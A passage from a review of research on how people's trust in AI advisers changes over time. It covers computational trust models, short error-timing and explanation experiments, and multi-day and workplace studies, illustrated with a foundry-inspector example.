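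Li and colleagues' model predicted individual decisions better than five rivals. Three were general-purpose prediction methods that did not include trust. The fourth assumed that people compare the expected gains from accepting and rejecting advice, and the fifth updated trust with a moving average. Removing the previous outcome from Li and colleagues' model worsened its predictions more than removing the features of the current task did. When more points were at stake, each estimated state was 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points more likely to persist from one decision to the next.

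The hidden states may not be levels of trust, so it is safer to interpret them as tendencies to accept advice. Li and colleagues never asked participants how much they trusted the system, and named the states low, medium and high according to how often people in each one accepted advice. Among people in the low state who had just accepted a prediction, those who learned that it was correct were 19 percentage points more likely to stay in the low state than those who learned that it was wrong. If the states measured trust, a correct prediction should have made people less likely to stay there. In the high state, a correct prediction made people 15 points more likely to stay, as expected. Participants also saw the AI's prediction before answering, so some who accepted it may have simply agreed with it.

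Other hidden-state models try to separate the effect of trust on behavior from the effects of task complexity and self-confidence. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a person supervises a robot and can let it work or intervene. The person's choice depends on a hidden trust state, high or low, and on the complexity of the current trial, so an intervention on a difficult trial doesn't necessarily mean that trust has fallen. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) adds a second hidden state for self-confidence, so it can account for the effect of self-confidence on reliance. Williams, Yuh and Jain trained the model on data from 340 people.

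### Trust that depends on the task

The models so far represent a person's trust as a single level at any given time. An inspector who trusts the adviser on cracks but not on gas bubbles has at least two levels of trust. Researchers could fit a separate model for each kind of defect, but then they could not use a long run of good verdicts on cracks to estimate how much she trusts the adviser on bubbles.

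Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how seeing a robot perform one task affects people's trust in it on others. They showed 32 people a household robot that picked up objects and moved around a room, and a simulated self-driving car that parked and drove through junctions. For each machine, participants rated their trust in it on three tasks, watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and then rated their trust on the original three again.

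Trust carried over mostly to similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, trust in a new task of the same category differed from trust in the demonstrated task by 0.28 points out of 7, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other category. Trust also carried over better from success on a hard task to easier tasks than from success on an easy task to harder ones. In the driving setting, trust in the two tasks differed by 1.25 points when people generalised to an easier task and by 2.43 points for a harder one.

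A general trust questionnaire missed much of this variation. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as the demonstration, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of another category. When people answer a question about "the robot", they seem to think of what they last saw it do.

Soh and colleagues therefore modelled trust as a function that maps a task description to a level of trust. Each task is a point in a space where similar tasks are close together. The effect of an outcome on trust in another task shrinks with the distance *d* between the two points, by the factor exp(−*d*²). If cracks in valves and cracks in pipes are 0.5 apart, the factor is 0.78, so the first verdict on a valve shifts trust on pipes by 78% as much as trust on valves. If gas bubbles are 1.5 away from valve cracks, the factor is about 0.11. These shifts apply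 to an unbounded score, which the model then converts to a value between 0 and 1.

The version that predicted best overall combined this rule with a small neural network that corrected its updates. For people left out of the fitting, its average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.158 for the household robot and 0.172 for the car, compared with 0.182 and 0.208 for a model with a single level of trust. The advantage was larger for tasks left out of the fitting, where the errors were 0.156 against 0.195 for the robot and 0.163 against 0.222 for the car.

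This gain came from adding an estimate of what people expected before they had seen anything, which let the model treat some tasks as harder from the start. The simplest version of the task-based model, which used similarity alone, predicted new people's trust in the car no better than the single-level model did.

The method depends on good descriptions of the tasks. Soh and colleagues placed tasks in the space according to the words in their names, and in one example the model predicted a trust of 0.83 in the household robot's ability to "navigate to the moon". A foundry could instead describe each casting by its alloy, thickness and type of defect. Participants saw only two demonstrations per setting, so the evidence doesn't show how trust spreads between tasks over months of use.

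### Reports that do not move

All of these models can describe a slow learner by giving new evidence a small weight. But a person who ignores most evidence and occasionally reacts strongly can look the same on average. Suppose the adviser's record justifies raising an estimate of its accuracy by 4 points after each of ten successes. One inspector raises her estimate by 2 points every time. Another raises hers by 4 points after five of the successes and doesn't change it after the other five. Both estimates end up 20 points higher, half of what the evidence justified, although only the first inspector learns slowly.

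Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, examined this difference. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 trials, ten each on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures (7,200 trials in all). On each trial, participants saw an AI system's answer, chose whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future. This is a belief about reliability, which is narrower than trust but closely related.

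The original analysis compared these estimates with a benchmark that works like the Beta model with both weights set to 1. Reported beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark, with a slope of 0.494. This average reflects a mixture of no movement and fairly large movements rather than consistently slow learning. From one trial to the next, 67.3% of the reports didn't change, while those that did had a slope of 0.949, almost the full amount. Biswas and colleagues don't treat 0.949 as people's true learning rate because leaving out the unchanged reports was bound to raise the slope.

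They then modelled the process in two steps, with belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The first step uses the size of the gap between the outcome and the person's previous belief to predict whether their report changes at all. For someone who believes the AI is right 80% of the time, a failure leaves a gap of 0.8 and a success a gap of 0.2. They estimate that the odds of a changed report are about 2.2 times as high after the failure as after the success. The second step predicts how far a changed report moves. Other things being equal, it moved by about 19% of the gap. This second model explained 43% of the variation in the size and direction of the changes.

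People may have learned even when their reported trust doesn't change. They may have rounded their answers, become tired of the question or thought the change too small to report. In the Beta example above, at a trust of 0.733, one more success raises trust by only 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, while a failure lowers it by half a point. An inspector who answers in whole numbers could report no change after most successes and a drop after a failure, even if her trust had been rising gradually. Coarse scales can therefore exaggerate how much failures reduce trust.

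Some of the people who never changed their estimates had something to learn. Their feedback was about as surprising as everyone else's, and by the end of a task their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for people who changed their estimate at least once.

Biswas and colleagues also asked which of 13 models best reproduced each person's ten reports on a task.

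| Model | Share of sequences it fitted best |
|---|---|
| Belief never changes | 35.5% |
| Smoothing with separate fractions for good and bad news | 26.1% |
| Belief changes only when the evidence is strong enough | 5.0% |
| Smoothing with one fraction | 4.3% |
| Standard Bayesian updating | 0.9% |
| The other eight models together | 28.2% |

These shares are weak evidence about individuals. The researchers generated artificial reports from seven of the models and checked whether their method could identify which model had produced them. It succeeded 60% of the time for the model in which belief never changes and 40% for smoothing with two fractions, but only 4% to 16% for four of the others. Ten reports are too few to tell most of the models apart. The method also penalises models for each extra parameter, which favours the one that has none. The researchers didn't test a Beta model with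 separate weights for successes and failures, so the results aren't evidence against Guo and Yang's version.

Failing to update was not a fixed trait either, since the model with no change fitted best on all three tasks for 17.5% of participants, but on only one or two tasks for another 30%. A foundry that finds an inspector's ratings flat for a month shouldn't conclude that she never learns. It could show her a summary of the adviser's recent record and see whether her ratings change.

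### How accurate the predictions are

Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, asked 53 people to look for soldiers in images with an AI system's advice, in five sessions with two days between them. Participants rated their trust after every ten images. The best of six statistical models for predicting these ratings was a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of tests on the data. It explained 70% of the variation in trust, with a typical error of 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

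Most of that accuracy came from knowing who the participant was. Without the first trust rating, the share of variation explained fell by 18 percentage points, and without the participant's identity number it fell by 9. Removing any record of events during the study changed it by about 2 points at most. An identity number can help only if the model was trained on other ratings from the same person, so the result doesn't show how well the tree would predict a new user's trust. Fer and colleagues also left out the first session because trust varied so much in it. This made prediction easier but removed the period in which trust changed most.

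The errors below are all on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | What it knew about the person | Error | Error of a simpler or older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model, drone task | First ten ratings, then every tenth | 0.072 | 0.101 |
| Decision tree, image search | Identity, first rating, advice and feedback | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Task-based model, household robot | Only what the person had watched | 0.158 | 0.182 |
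| Task-based model, self-driving car | Only what the person had watched | 0.172 | 0.208 |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because the first two rows give root mean square errors, the last two give average absolute errors, and the tasks were different. Differences between rows mostly reflect how much information each model had about the person in advance. Nobody has yet run all of these models on the same people, so the fairest comparisons are within a row, where each newer model beat its rival by 13% to 29%. Li and colleagues' model isn't in the table because it predicts choices instead of ratings.

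For the foundry, this suggests starting with the Beta model and a few early ratings from each inspector, then checking that the model predicts her next rating more accurately than repeating her last one. Researchers would also need to learn soon after each verdict whether it was right. Guo and Yang assumed immediate feedback, but a foundry may learn of a missed crack only when a customer complains.

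### What simulations can and cannot show

Some researchers run models without any users to see what their assumptions lead to. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams of people and robots working through tasks for the equivalent of about 33 hours. To check the simulation, Kalluri compared the links between trust and eight factors, such as reliability and expertise, with those in a published analysis of many experiments. Four of the eight links fell within the published ranges. This is a modest success, especially since Kalluri had used the same analysis to set some of the simulation's parameters.

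Each failure in the simulation had 1.5 times the effect of a success, yet over a whole run the simulated people lost only 0.31 points of trust for every point they gained. Kalluri explains this partly by the rarity of failures, but losses were also smaller than gains when robots failed 70% of the time. Other rules in the program, such as those that let robots rebuild trust by communicating, must have outweighed the failures.

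One scenario gives a reason to doubt those rules. Simulated people who began with a trust of 70 out of 100 and worked with robots that were 40% reliable ended at 73. Others, who began at 20 and worked with robots that were 90% reliable, ended at 38. Kalluri concludes that trust and performance can diverge. The simpler interpretation is that simulated trust stays close to where it starts, and we can't learn from a simulation whether the same is true of people.

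*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking a system less often. It simulates users and developers who copy whichever strategies are most successful, a process that would be hard to study in a laboratory. One type of user checks every round until the developer has behaved well for a set number of rounds, and then checks only occasionally. Over 100 rounds, a user who switches after ten good rounds and then checks a tenth of the time makes about 19 checks instead of 100.

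In the long run, users abandoned unsafe systems, widely adopted them or widely adopted safe ones. The last outcome required penalties for unsafe systems that exceeded the extra cost of making them safe, and checks low enough in cost for users to keep making some. The result shows that complete trust can undermine itself, since developers have less reason to be careful when nobody checks. How often this happens depends on costs and habits that Bashir and colleagues assumed rather than measured.

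Simulations are more directly useful for planning a study. Before recruiting anyone, the foundry's researchers could simulate 30 inspectors, some who learn slowly and some who rarely update, and generate eight weeks of Friday ratings for each. If their analysis can't distinguish the two groups even when the researchers know who belongs to which, it won't work with real inspectors, and the researchers will need to collect ratings more often or use a finer scale.

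## Experiments that track trust across a single session

A mathematical model can predict how far trust should fall after an error, but to test the prediction, researchers need to control when errors happen. In a typical experiment, people work through a series of cases with an AI system, usually for an hour or less. The researchers decide how often the system is right, when it fails and how it explains itself, and they record how trust or reliance changes during the session.

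### What a single error costs

Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) tested 50 licensed US pharmacists in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*. In each case, the pharmacist compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a photograph of the prescribed drug, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist did 100 cases alone and 200 with an AI system that recognised pills.

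For half of the 200, the system showed its assessment before the pharmacist decided, with ticks and crosses for features such as the pill's colour and shape. For the other half, it showed a message only if its assessment differed from the pharmacist's decision, prompting the pharmacist to confirm or change that decision. After every case with the system, pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

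The AI was right in about 79% of cases. It is normally 98.5% accurate, but the researchers chose a larger share of images that it naturally gets wrong so that the pharmacists would see enough mistakes. Trust changed by an average of 3.0 points after a correct assessment and 15.8 points after a wrong one. Trust also depended on its previous level and became steadier with experience, so the three regularities that Guo and Yang describe held for professionals doing a realistic version of their own work.

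These two averages can't fully describe how trust changed. If every change had gone in the expected direction, 79 successes and 21 failures would have lowered trust by about 96 points, nearly the whole scale. Kim and colleagues excluded changes more than three standard deviations from the mean, about 3% of the total, and some of these may have been large recoveries after an error.

Trust changed by an average of 15.8 points when the AI interrupted and 2.8 points when it did not. Kim and colleagues suggest that interruptions strongly influence trust, but much of this gap arises because the AI is usually wrong when it interrupts. Pharmacists rarely make mistakes, so a system that interrupts only when it disagrees with them will mostly interrupt when they are right. If a pharmacist is right 97% of the time and the AI 79%, and their mistakes are unrelated, about nine in ten interruptions are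 mistakes by the AI.

It is fairer to compare cases where the AI made the same kind of error, so the figures below are for correctly filled bottles that the AI wrongly classified as mismatches.

| How the AI's error appeared | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| It interrupted a pharmacist who was right | −18.1 |
| It was visible before the pharmacist decided | −16.0 |
| It silently agreed with a pharmacist who was also wrong | −10.8 |

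An interruption added about 2 points to a loss of 16 (p = 0.008). Pharmacists seem to have blamed the AI less when they had made the same mistake, though that estimate is based on few cases and could plausibly range from −5.6 to −16.0.

The labels for the two kinds of error may have been swapped, so it is less certain which kind these figures describe. When advice came first, the design called for about 800 cases in which the AI wrongly rejected a correct bottle, but the paper lists 76. It lists 800 cases in which the AI accepted the wrong pills.

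Kim and colleagues measured trust but did not analyse how it affected the pharmacists' later decisions. They cite conflicting earlier evidence on when to give advice. Physicians in one study diagnosed more accurately when advice came after their own judgment, but veterinary radiologists in another did better when it came first. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, a study of deepfake detection, the timing of advice made no difference to performance. A model fitted to people's choices suggested that their willingness to agree with the AI depended on how capable they expected it to be.

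### Explanations before, during and after errors

*Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how explanations change people's reactions to AI errors. In the study, 280 online participants in the United States screened X-ray images of 39 bags. For each bag, an AI system reported whether it had found a prohibited object, such as a gun or a knife. Participants said whether they agreed, and could then open the bag to check its contents, which delayed them by ten seconds. They earned 15 cents for each correct result on top of a fixed payment.

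The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. All three errors were false alarms for some participants and missed objects for others. Some participants saw no explanations. The rest saw either a map highlighting the part of the image that most influenced the AI's decision, or two images of similar objects from its training data. They saw these explanations for every bag, only for difficult bags or only on request.

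Agreement with the AI fell sharply during the errors and then recovered. Among people who saw either no explanations or one for every bag, the odds of agreeing were 73 times as high before the errors as during them, and 87 times as high afterwards. The drop is weak evidence of lost trust because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose errors that were easy to see, and someone who notices a knife the AI missed will disagree with that verdict however much she trusts the system. Agreement with the later, correct verdicts is a better test of trust. It recovered, although an average over 24 bags could hide a brief dip at the start.

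The type of explanation changed how far agreement fell. During the errors, people who saw highlighted areas had 0.30 times the odds of agreeing with the AI compared with people who saw similar objects. For example, if 20% of the people who saw similar objects accepted a wrong verdict, about 7% of those who saw highlighted areas would have. People who saw similar objects also made worse final decisions during the errors, but not before or after them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the highlighted areas exposed where the AI had gone wrong, while the similar objects gave people false confidence in it.

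Explanations had less effect when compared with no explanation at all. Similar objects raised agreement throughout the session, but there was no clear evidence that explanations affected how agreement changed over time (p = 0.20). Stated trust did not differ significantly between people with and without explanations.

The type of error affected how participants checked the AI's verdicts.

| Odds after false alarms compared with misses | During the three errors | Over the next 24 bags |
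|---|---|---|
| Opening the bag | 3.4 times as high | No clear difference |
| Asking for an explanation, where optional | 30 times as high | No clear difference |
| Agreeing with the AI | No clear difference | 0.83 times as high |

The difference may come from the explanations rather than the errors. The explanation for a false alarm included an image, while the explanation for a miss was only a sentence stating that the AI had found nothing, so participants had little reason to request it. Participants also requested explanations less often after the errors than before them. Wang and colleagues think this may signal a decline in trust, but habituation could produce the same pattern, since participants knew by then what the explanations looked like.

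Participants completed the TIAS before the first bag and after the last, and most of their answers became more favourable despite the errors. One possible reason is that the AI did better than the 84.7% accuracy the researchers had told them about, getting 36 of the 39 bags right, or 92%. Participants who got explanations on request ended with more trust than those who got one for every bag. Wang and colleagues suspect that constant explanations overloaded people. But with only two questionnaires, the researchers couldn't tell when the difference appeared.

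In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Kahr and colleagues measured trust throughout a session in which participants estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers varied the AI's accuracy and whether its explanations resembled human reasoning. Participants trusted the accurate AI more. Their stated trust in it rose over the 20 cases, and their reliance on it did not decline. Human-like explanations raised trust only when the AI was accurate.

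*Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) reports a fuller analysis of this design, in which participants gave an estimate before and after seeing the advice. A repeat of the experiment produced comparable results. The study also found that trust in earlier cases was linked to trust and reliance in later ones, and that earlier reliance was linked to later trust. A good or bad start can therefore affect the rest of a session, even if the system's accuracy never changes.

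These experiments only partly support the older work on explanations. Among Holliday and colleagues' 15 participants, trust rose and then fell back in the group that saw explanations and declined in the group that didn't. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Evolution Over Time in Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, studied 160 online workers who reviewed news stories with the help of an AI system. The researchers measured trust by asking the workers to estimate the system's accuracy three times. Most of those who saw the important words highlighted raised their estimate the second time and lowered it the third, much like Holliday and colleagues' group with explanations. But workers without explanations often raised their estimates steadily, the opposite of what Holliday and colleagues found.

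The later studies confirm that explanations can change the course of trust, but the direction of the effect varies with the type of explanation and whether the system is right. There is less evidence that explanations change initial trust. Wang and colleagues gave participants the first trust questionnaire before the main task began, and found the clearest difference between their two types of explanation during the system's errors.

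### Early and late errors

Whether early or late errors seem to do more harm depends partly on how researchers combine the ratings, as in the two studies that Ebinger and colleagues compared. Suppose a user judges 14 cases and rates her trust after each one. Her trust starts at 70 out of 100. One error lowers it by 20 points, and each correct verdict restores 2 points until it is back at 70.

| | Error in case 1 | Error in case 14 |
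|---|---|---|
| Immediate loss of trust | 20 | 20 |
| Final rating | 70 | 50 |
| Average rating | 62.1 | 68.6 |

The late error looks worse by the final rating, and the early one looks worse by the average.

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) measured trust with a final rating. The 364 online participants each saw 14 images that a simulated AI had classified. The AI either made no errors or made one false alarm, which was minor or severe and came first, last or at a random point. Participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children.

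On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. Severity made a larger difference among late errors, where trust averaged 2.72 after a severe error and 3.35 after a minor one. One participant wrote that the AI had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". In the military setting, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than after no error, but the difference was not significant in the social media setting.

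Freel and colleagues attribute the low ratings after late errors partly to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight. They also note that a late error leaves less opportunity for trust to recover. Their single rating can't separate these two explanations or show how long the loss of trust would have lasted.

*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tracked trust as 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Stated trust fell after both early and late errors and quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people become more tolerant of occasional errors once a system has performed well. This is plausible, but a significant fall after early errors and a non-significant fall after late ones don't show that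 the two falls differed in size.

The pharmacists in Kim and colleagues' study provide more direct evidence of growing tolerance. Each further error changed their trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before. Over the 21 or so errors in 100 cases, their reaction shrank by about 8 points, half the size of the average reaction. However, some pharmacists may have grown tired of moving the slider, and those who had already lost trust had less room to lower their ratings. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study showed no such tolerance. Their trust fell by about a third whether the failure came early or late.

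*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports that the timing of an error no longer significantly affected reliance when users had more control over how to use an algorithm's predictions. An inspector who can give the adviser's verdict as much weight as she likes may therefore respond differently to the timing of an error than one who has to accept or reject the verdict.

Trust does not always recover quickly. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2023), people bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. A few confidently wrong answers lowered both trust and performance, which recovered very slowly. A confident error may do lasting damage because it makes people doubt the system's confidence ratings as well as its answers. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues varied how confident the AI was when it made an error, so their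 experiments don't test this finding.

An early error probably reduces reliance somewhat more than a late one, though the evidence for this is modest. A late error leaves trust lower at the end of the session, partly because the session ends before trust can recover.

### Different people behind one average

Mohseni and colleagues grouped participants by how each person's three estimates of the system's accuracy changed. The estimates rose and then fell for 36.3% of participants, rose steadily for 23.6%, fell steadily for 21.0%, stayed the same for 10.8%, and fell and then rose for 8.3%. Averaging all the estimates would have hidden that some participants steadily lost confidence in the system while a similar number steadily gained it.

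Three ratings can hardly form any other pattern, so people who answered at random would also have fallen into these five groups, and the groups aren't evidence of five types of user. But random answers should fall and then rise as often as they rise and then fall, and rising then falling was more than four times as common. Something tended to raise estimates in the middle of the session. It could have been the explanations, or just an easier set of stories, which would have affected people of every type.

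The link with explanations is better evidence of a real difference, because the patterns differed between groups shown different explanations (p = 0.033). But researchers would need to retest the same people to learn whether each person's pattern is stable. Chung and Yang's groups are based on much more data, with 100 ratings per person, but also come from a single session.

Differences between users are easier to interpret when researchers record them in advance. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* compared people with and without AI experience.

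| With text explanations | No AI experience | AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| Switched to wrong advice (over-reliance) | 73.3% | 36.9% |

Text explanations persuaded inexperienced people almost as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right. Experienced people were better at telling right advice from wrong, but they rejected almost half of the right advice. Bar charts misled experienced people more than any other format did, leading them to switch to wrong advice 59.0% of the time. A designer who chose a format by its average effect could therefore pick one that works badly for half of the users.

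Expertise in the task may matter too. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work by Nourani and colleagues in which first impressions affected domain experts more than laypeople, who usually overestimated the AI's accuracy and trusted it too much. If the foundry's experienced inspectors resemble those experts, a bad first morning with the adviser could make them reluctant to use it, while new inspectors continue to follow its advice.

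Researchers can also lose a group by excluding it from the analysis. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 79 people could choose whether to see explanations. The researchers left out of the main comparisons eight people who had not viewed explanations both before and after the errors. This makes sense when studying the effects of explanations, but people who don't ask for explanations may be those who trust the AI most or care least about the task. Without them, we can learn little from the results about how on-request explanations would work for a whole team.

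### What an hour with paid strangers leaves out

A single session can't easily reproduce a realistic error rate. At its normal accuracy of 98.5%, Kim and colleagues' system would make one or two errors in 100 cases. The experiment included 21 errors in 100 cases, and a pharmacist would need to check about 1,400 bottles to see that many at the normal rate. The researchers acknowledge that people may react differently when errors are rare. A pharmacist who hasn't seen an error for a month might be more shocked by the next one, or might not notice it.

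Participants also have little to lose, although Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability. Wang and colleagues' participants lost 15 cents if they missed a gun, and Freel and colleagues' participants only imagined a military threat. Recruiting professionals partly solves this problem, since pharmacists know what a wrong pill can do, but Kim and colleagues used photographs of pills, so no patient was at risk.

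Feedback is another difference. Kim and colleagues told pharmacists after each case whether the AI had been right, so the pharmacists could adjust their trust immediately. An inspector who learns of missed cracks only from later complaints could keep gaining trust until then, because she has seen no errors. Wang and colleagues came closer to this situation by revealing the answer only if participants opened the bag, but they also made the errors easy to spot.

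A one-hour session is too short for many of the changes that matter in a team. Participants don't hear colleagues complain about the system, work with an updated version of it or become skilled enough to manage without it. The session also ends before they could gradually stop using it. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, a study of logistics experts who had worked with a planning system for years, criticises laboratory research for lacking realism and often ignoring how trust develops.

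Kahr's doctoral thesis *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, which combines the legal experiments with longer studies, concludes that trust and reliance change differently over time. It also warns that trust can recover when it shouldn't. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, recovery was justified because the AI made no more mistakes. But if an AI adviser in a foundry had started to miss a new type of crack, inspectors would be wrong to trust it again after a few good days. A session in which researchers have arranged for the AI to improve can't show whether inspectors would notice the problem.

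## Studies lasting days to months

Someone who loses trust in a system during a one-hour session may have forgotten why by the next morning, or may decide never to use the system again. Researchers have to follow up with the same people on later days to find out which happens, and few have done so.

### A fault on the fourth of seven days

*Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024) followed 171 people for seven working days. Each day, participants studied a text about a new technology and took a five-question quiz on it. A learning assistant called PLANT recommended passages to study and presented them in a personalised format, such as highlighted text or bullet points. Participants believed PLANT was an AI system, but the researchers had prepared its recommendations by hand. Following the recommendations saved time, though participants could always read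 the full text.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. PLANT gave two groups correct recommendations all week but recommended the wrong passages to the other two on day four. One group in each pair could open a short description of how PLANT worked. After the fault, the affected group with access to this description also received a notice that one of PLANT's language models had malfunctioned and that the problem was now fixed, with a button for more detail. Participants rated their trust after every quiz.

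| Average trust, 0 to 100 | People | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with explanations | 37 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| Correct, without | 52 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Faulty, with explanations | 46 | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Faulty, without | 36 | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

The fault lowered trust by about 10 points. A day later, the group with explanations had regained all of the lost trust, while the group without them had regained less than half.

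Zafari and colleagues' evidence that explanations speed up recovery is somewhat better than they suggest. They conclude that their data don't support this hypothesis, because the two groups' trust on day five did not differ significantly (p = 0.19). But the hypothesis concerned the increase in trust from day four to day five, which was 11.4 points with an explanation and 3.9 without, a significant difference (p < 0.05). The explanation may not have been what helped, however, since the notice also promised that the problem was fixed. The researchers tested recovery only up to day five, so their analysis doesn't show whether the group without an explanation caught up by day seven.

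The wording of the questions may account for part of the fall. One item asked what percentage of the time PLANT had performed exactly as instructed. Someone who counted would have answered 75% on day four and 80% on day five, close to the averages in the group without explanations. This may be a coincidence, since the same count would have given 100% on day three. But a question about how often a system has worked measures users' memory of its record as well as their attitude to it.

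The study also reports a trend for explanations to help even when nobody opened them. This claim rests mainly on 18 interviews and a focus group, in which several participants said they would want explanations available even if they never used them. The ratings offer little evidence that having the option raises trust. On day one, trust averaged 86.2 among people who could open an explanation and 85.0 among those who could not (p = 0.56). In the two groups that saw no fault, explanations made no significant difference over the week.

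### Three days with an image classifier

In *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Bernardo and Seva (2023) asked people to imagine they were helping to build a database of species found in the Philippines. On each of three consecutive days, participants identified the species in 25 photographs. An AI system suggested and explained an answer, which participants could replace with their own. For each photograph, they rated the system's usefulness, their emotions and their trust. Of 123 people, 103 supplied usable data.

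Bernardo and Seva report how strongly these measures were linked on different days, not whether average trust rose or fell. Larger numbers in the table mean stronger links.

| Link | Day 1 | Day 3 | Evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and trust | 2.43 | 0.68 | p < 0.01 |
| Usefulness and reliance | 2.27 | 1.57 | p = 0.02 |
| Trust and reliance | 0.58 | 0.45 | p = 0.046 |
| Emotion and trust | 1.66 | 1.81 | p = 0.33 |
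| Emotion and reliance | 0.74 | 0.60 | p = 0.45 |

Usefulness became a weaker predictor of trust and reliance, while the links with emotion showed no clear change. The link between trust and reliance also appeared to weaken, but this is doubtful because the link was not significant on the first day.

Interviews with about a third of the participants suggest a reason. On the first day, they studied the explanations to learn the system's limits. By the third, they used explanations more as cues than as sources of information, and they finished about four minutes sooner. This fits the idea that users need less explanation as they learn, but everyone saw explanations, so the change could equally come from growing familiarity with the AI system. Each rating in the analysis was a running average since the first day, so the third-day figures partly repeat earlier ones.

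Bernardo and Seva recommend that designers of long-term systems focus on the emotional effect of explanations. Following this advice could increase over-reliance if the explanations make people feel confident without helping them spot errors. The study did not separate reliance on right answers from reliance on wrong ones.

### Kinds of trust that move separately

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus in three waves over about six months. The questions were about AI tools in general, and by the third wave every respondent used ChatGPT.

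| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Perceived reliability, 1 to 8 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Perceived data safety, 1 to 8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

Respondents came to see AI as more reliable but less safe with their data, which suggests that the two answers did not reflect one general attitude. A researcher who averaged the two answers would have got 5.0, 5.3 and 4.9, and might have concluded that trust had barely changed.

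The two ratings can diverge because people base them on different information. Daily users often find out whether an answer was right, but they can't see what a company does with the text they enter. In Lee and See's terms, reliability concerns the system's performance, while data safety has more to do with its purpose and the people behind it. An inspector could become more confident in her adviser's verdicts while growing more suspicious that her manager uses the adviser's logs to judge her.

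The survey is weak evidence for this. People joined and left between waves, so the totals don't give a dropout rate, though at least 13 of the 36 people in the second wave must have missed the third. The share of women rose from 33% to 61% between those waves. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests. If we treat the first and third waves as separate groups, the rise in reliability is about 2.1 times its standard error and the fall in data safety is about 1.7 times. Chance or a different mix of respondents could explain much of both changes.

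*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Rexin et al., 2025) found a similar separation in a study that followed the same people throughout. It surveyed 71 computer science students about GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that writes and explains code, before and after a lecture on Copilot and again after they had used it for a 10-day project. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that they knew how Copilot would behave rose from 2.59 to 3.83. Their agreement that they believed its output even when they weren't certain it was correct rose only from 2.42 to 2.55.

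Shah and colleagues also asked students directly whether their trust had changed during the project. About three-quarters reported a change, with 28 saying their trust had risen and 26 saying it had fallen. Average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" hardly reflected these changes, rising only from 3.08 to 3.15.

### Trials in workplaces

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) compared people who had an AI system with people who did not, which none of the preceding studies did. The researchers randomly assigned engineers at a large software company who had never used Copilot either to start using it or to continue without it for three weeks. The engineers kept daily diaries and answered the same questions about AI coding tools before and after.

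Engineers who received Copilot came to like AI coding tools more (from 2.72 to 3.61 out of 5) and find them more useful (from 2.93 to 3.51). Their trust did not change significantly. Their rating of whether the tools generate correct code rose from 2.71 to 3.0, a borderline result (p = 0.051). Asking engineers whether they like a tool is therefore a poor substitute for asking whether they trust it, since they may enjoy suggestions that save typing and still check every line.

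The final comparison included only 35 engineers with Copilot and 29 without, so it could have missed a modest change in trust. It also left out people who had not followed their instructions, which weakens the benefit of random assignment. The trial measured trust only twice, so it can't show whether trust rose and fell in between.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) reports a longer trial, a six-month randomised experiment across several industries that recorded how long employees spent on email, in meetings and on documents. Such records show whether a tool becomes part of people's routine, but not whether they trust it. A trial of this length in which employees also reported their trust every few weeks would be far more informative than either study.

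### What longer studies gain and lose

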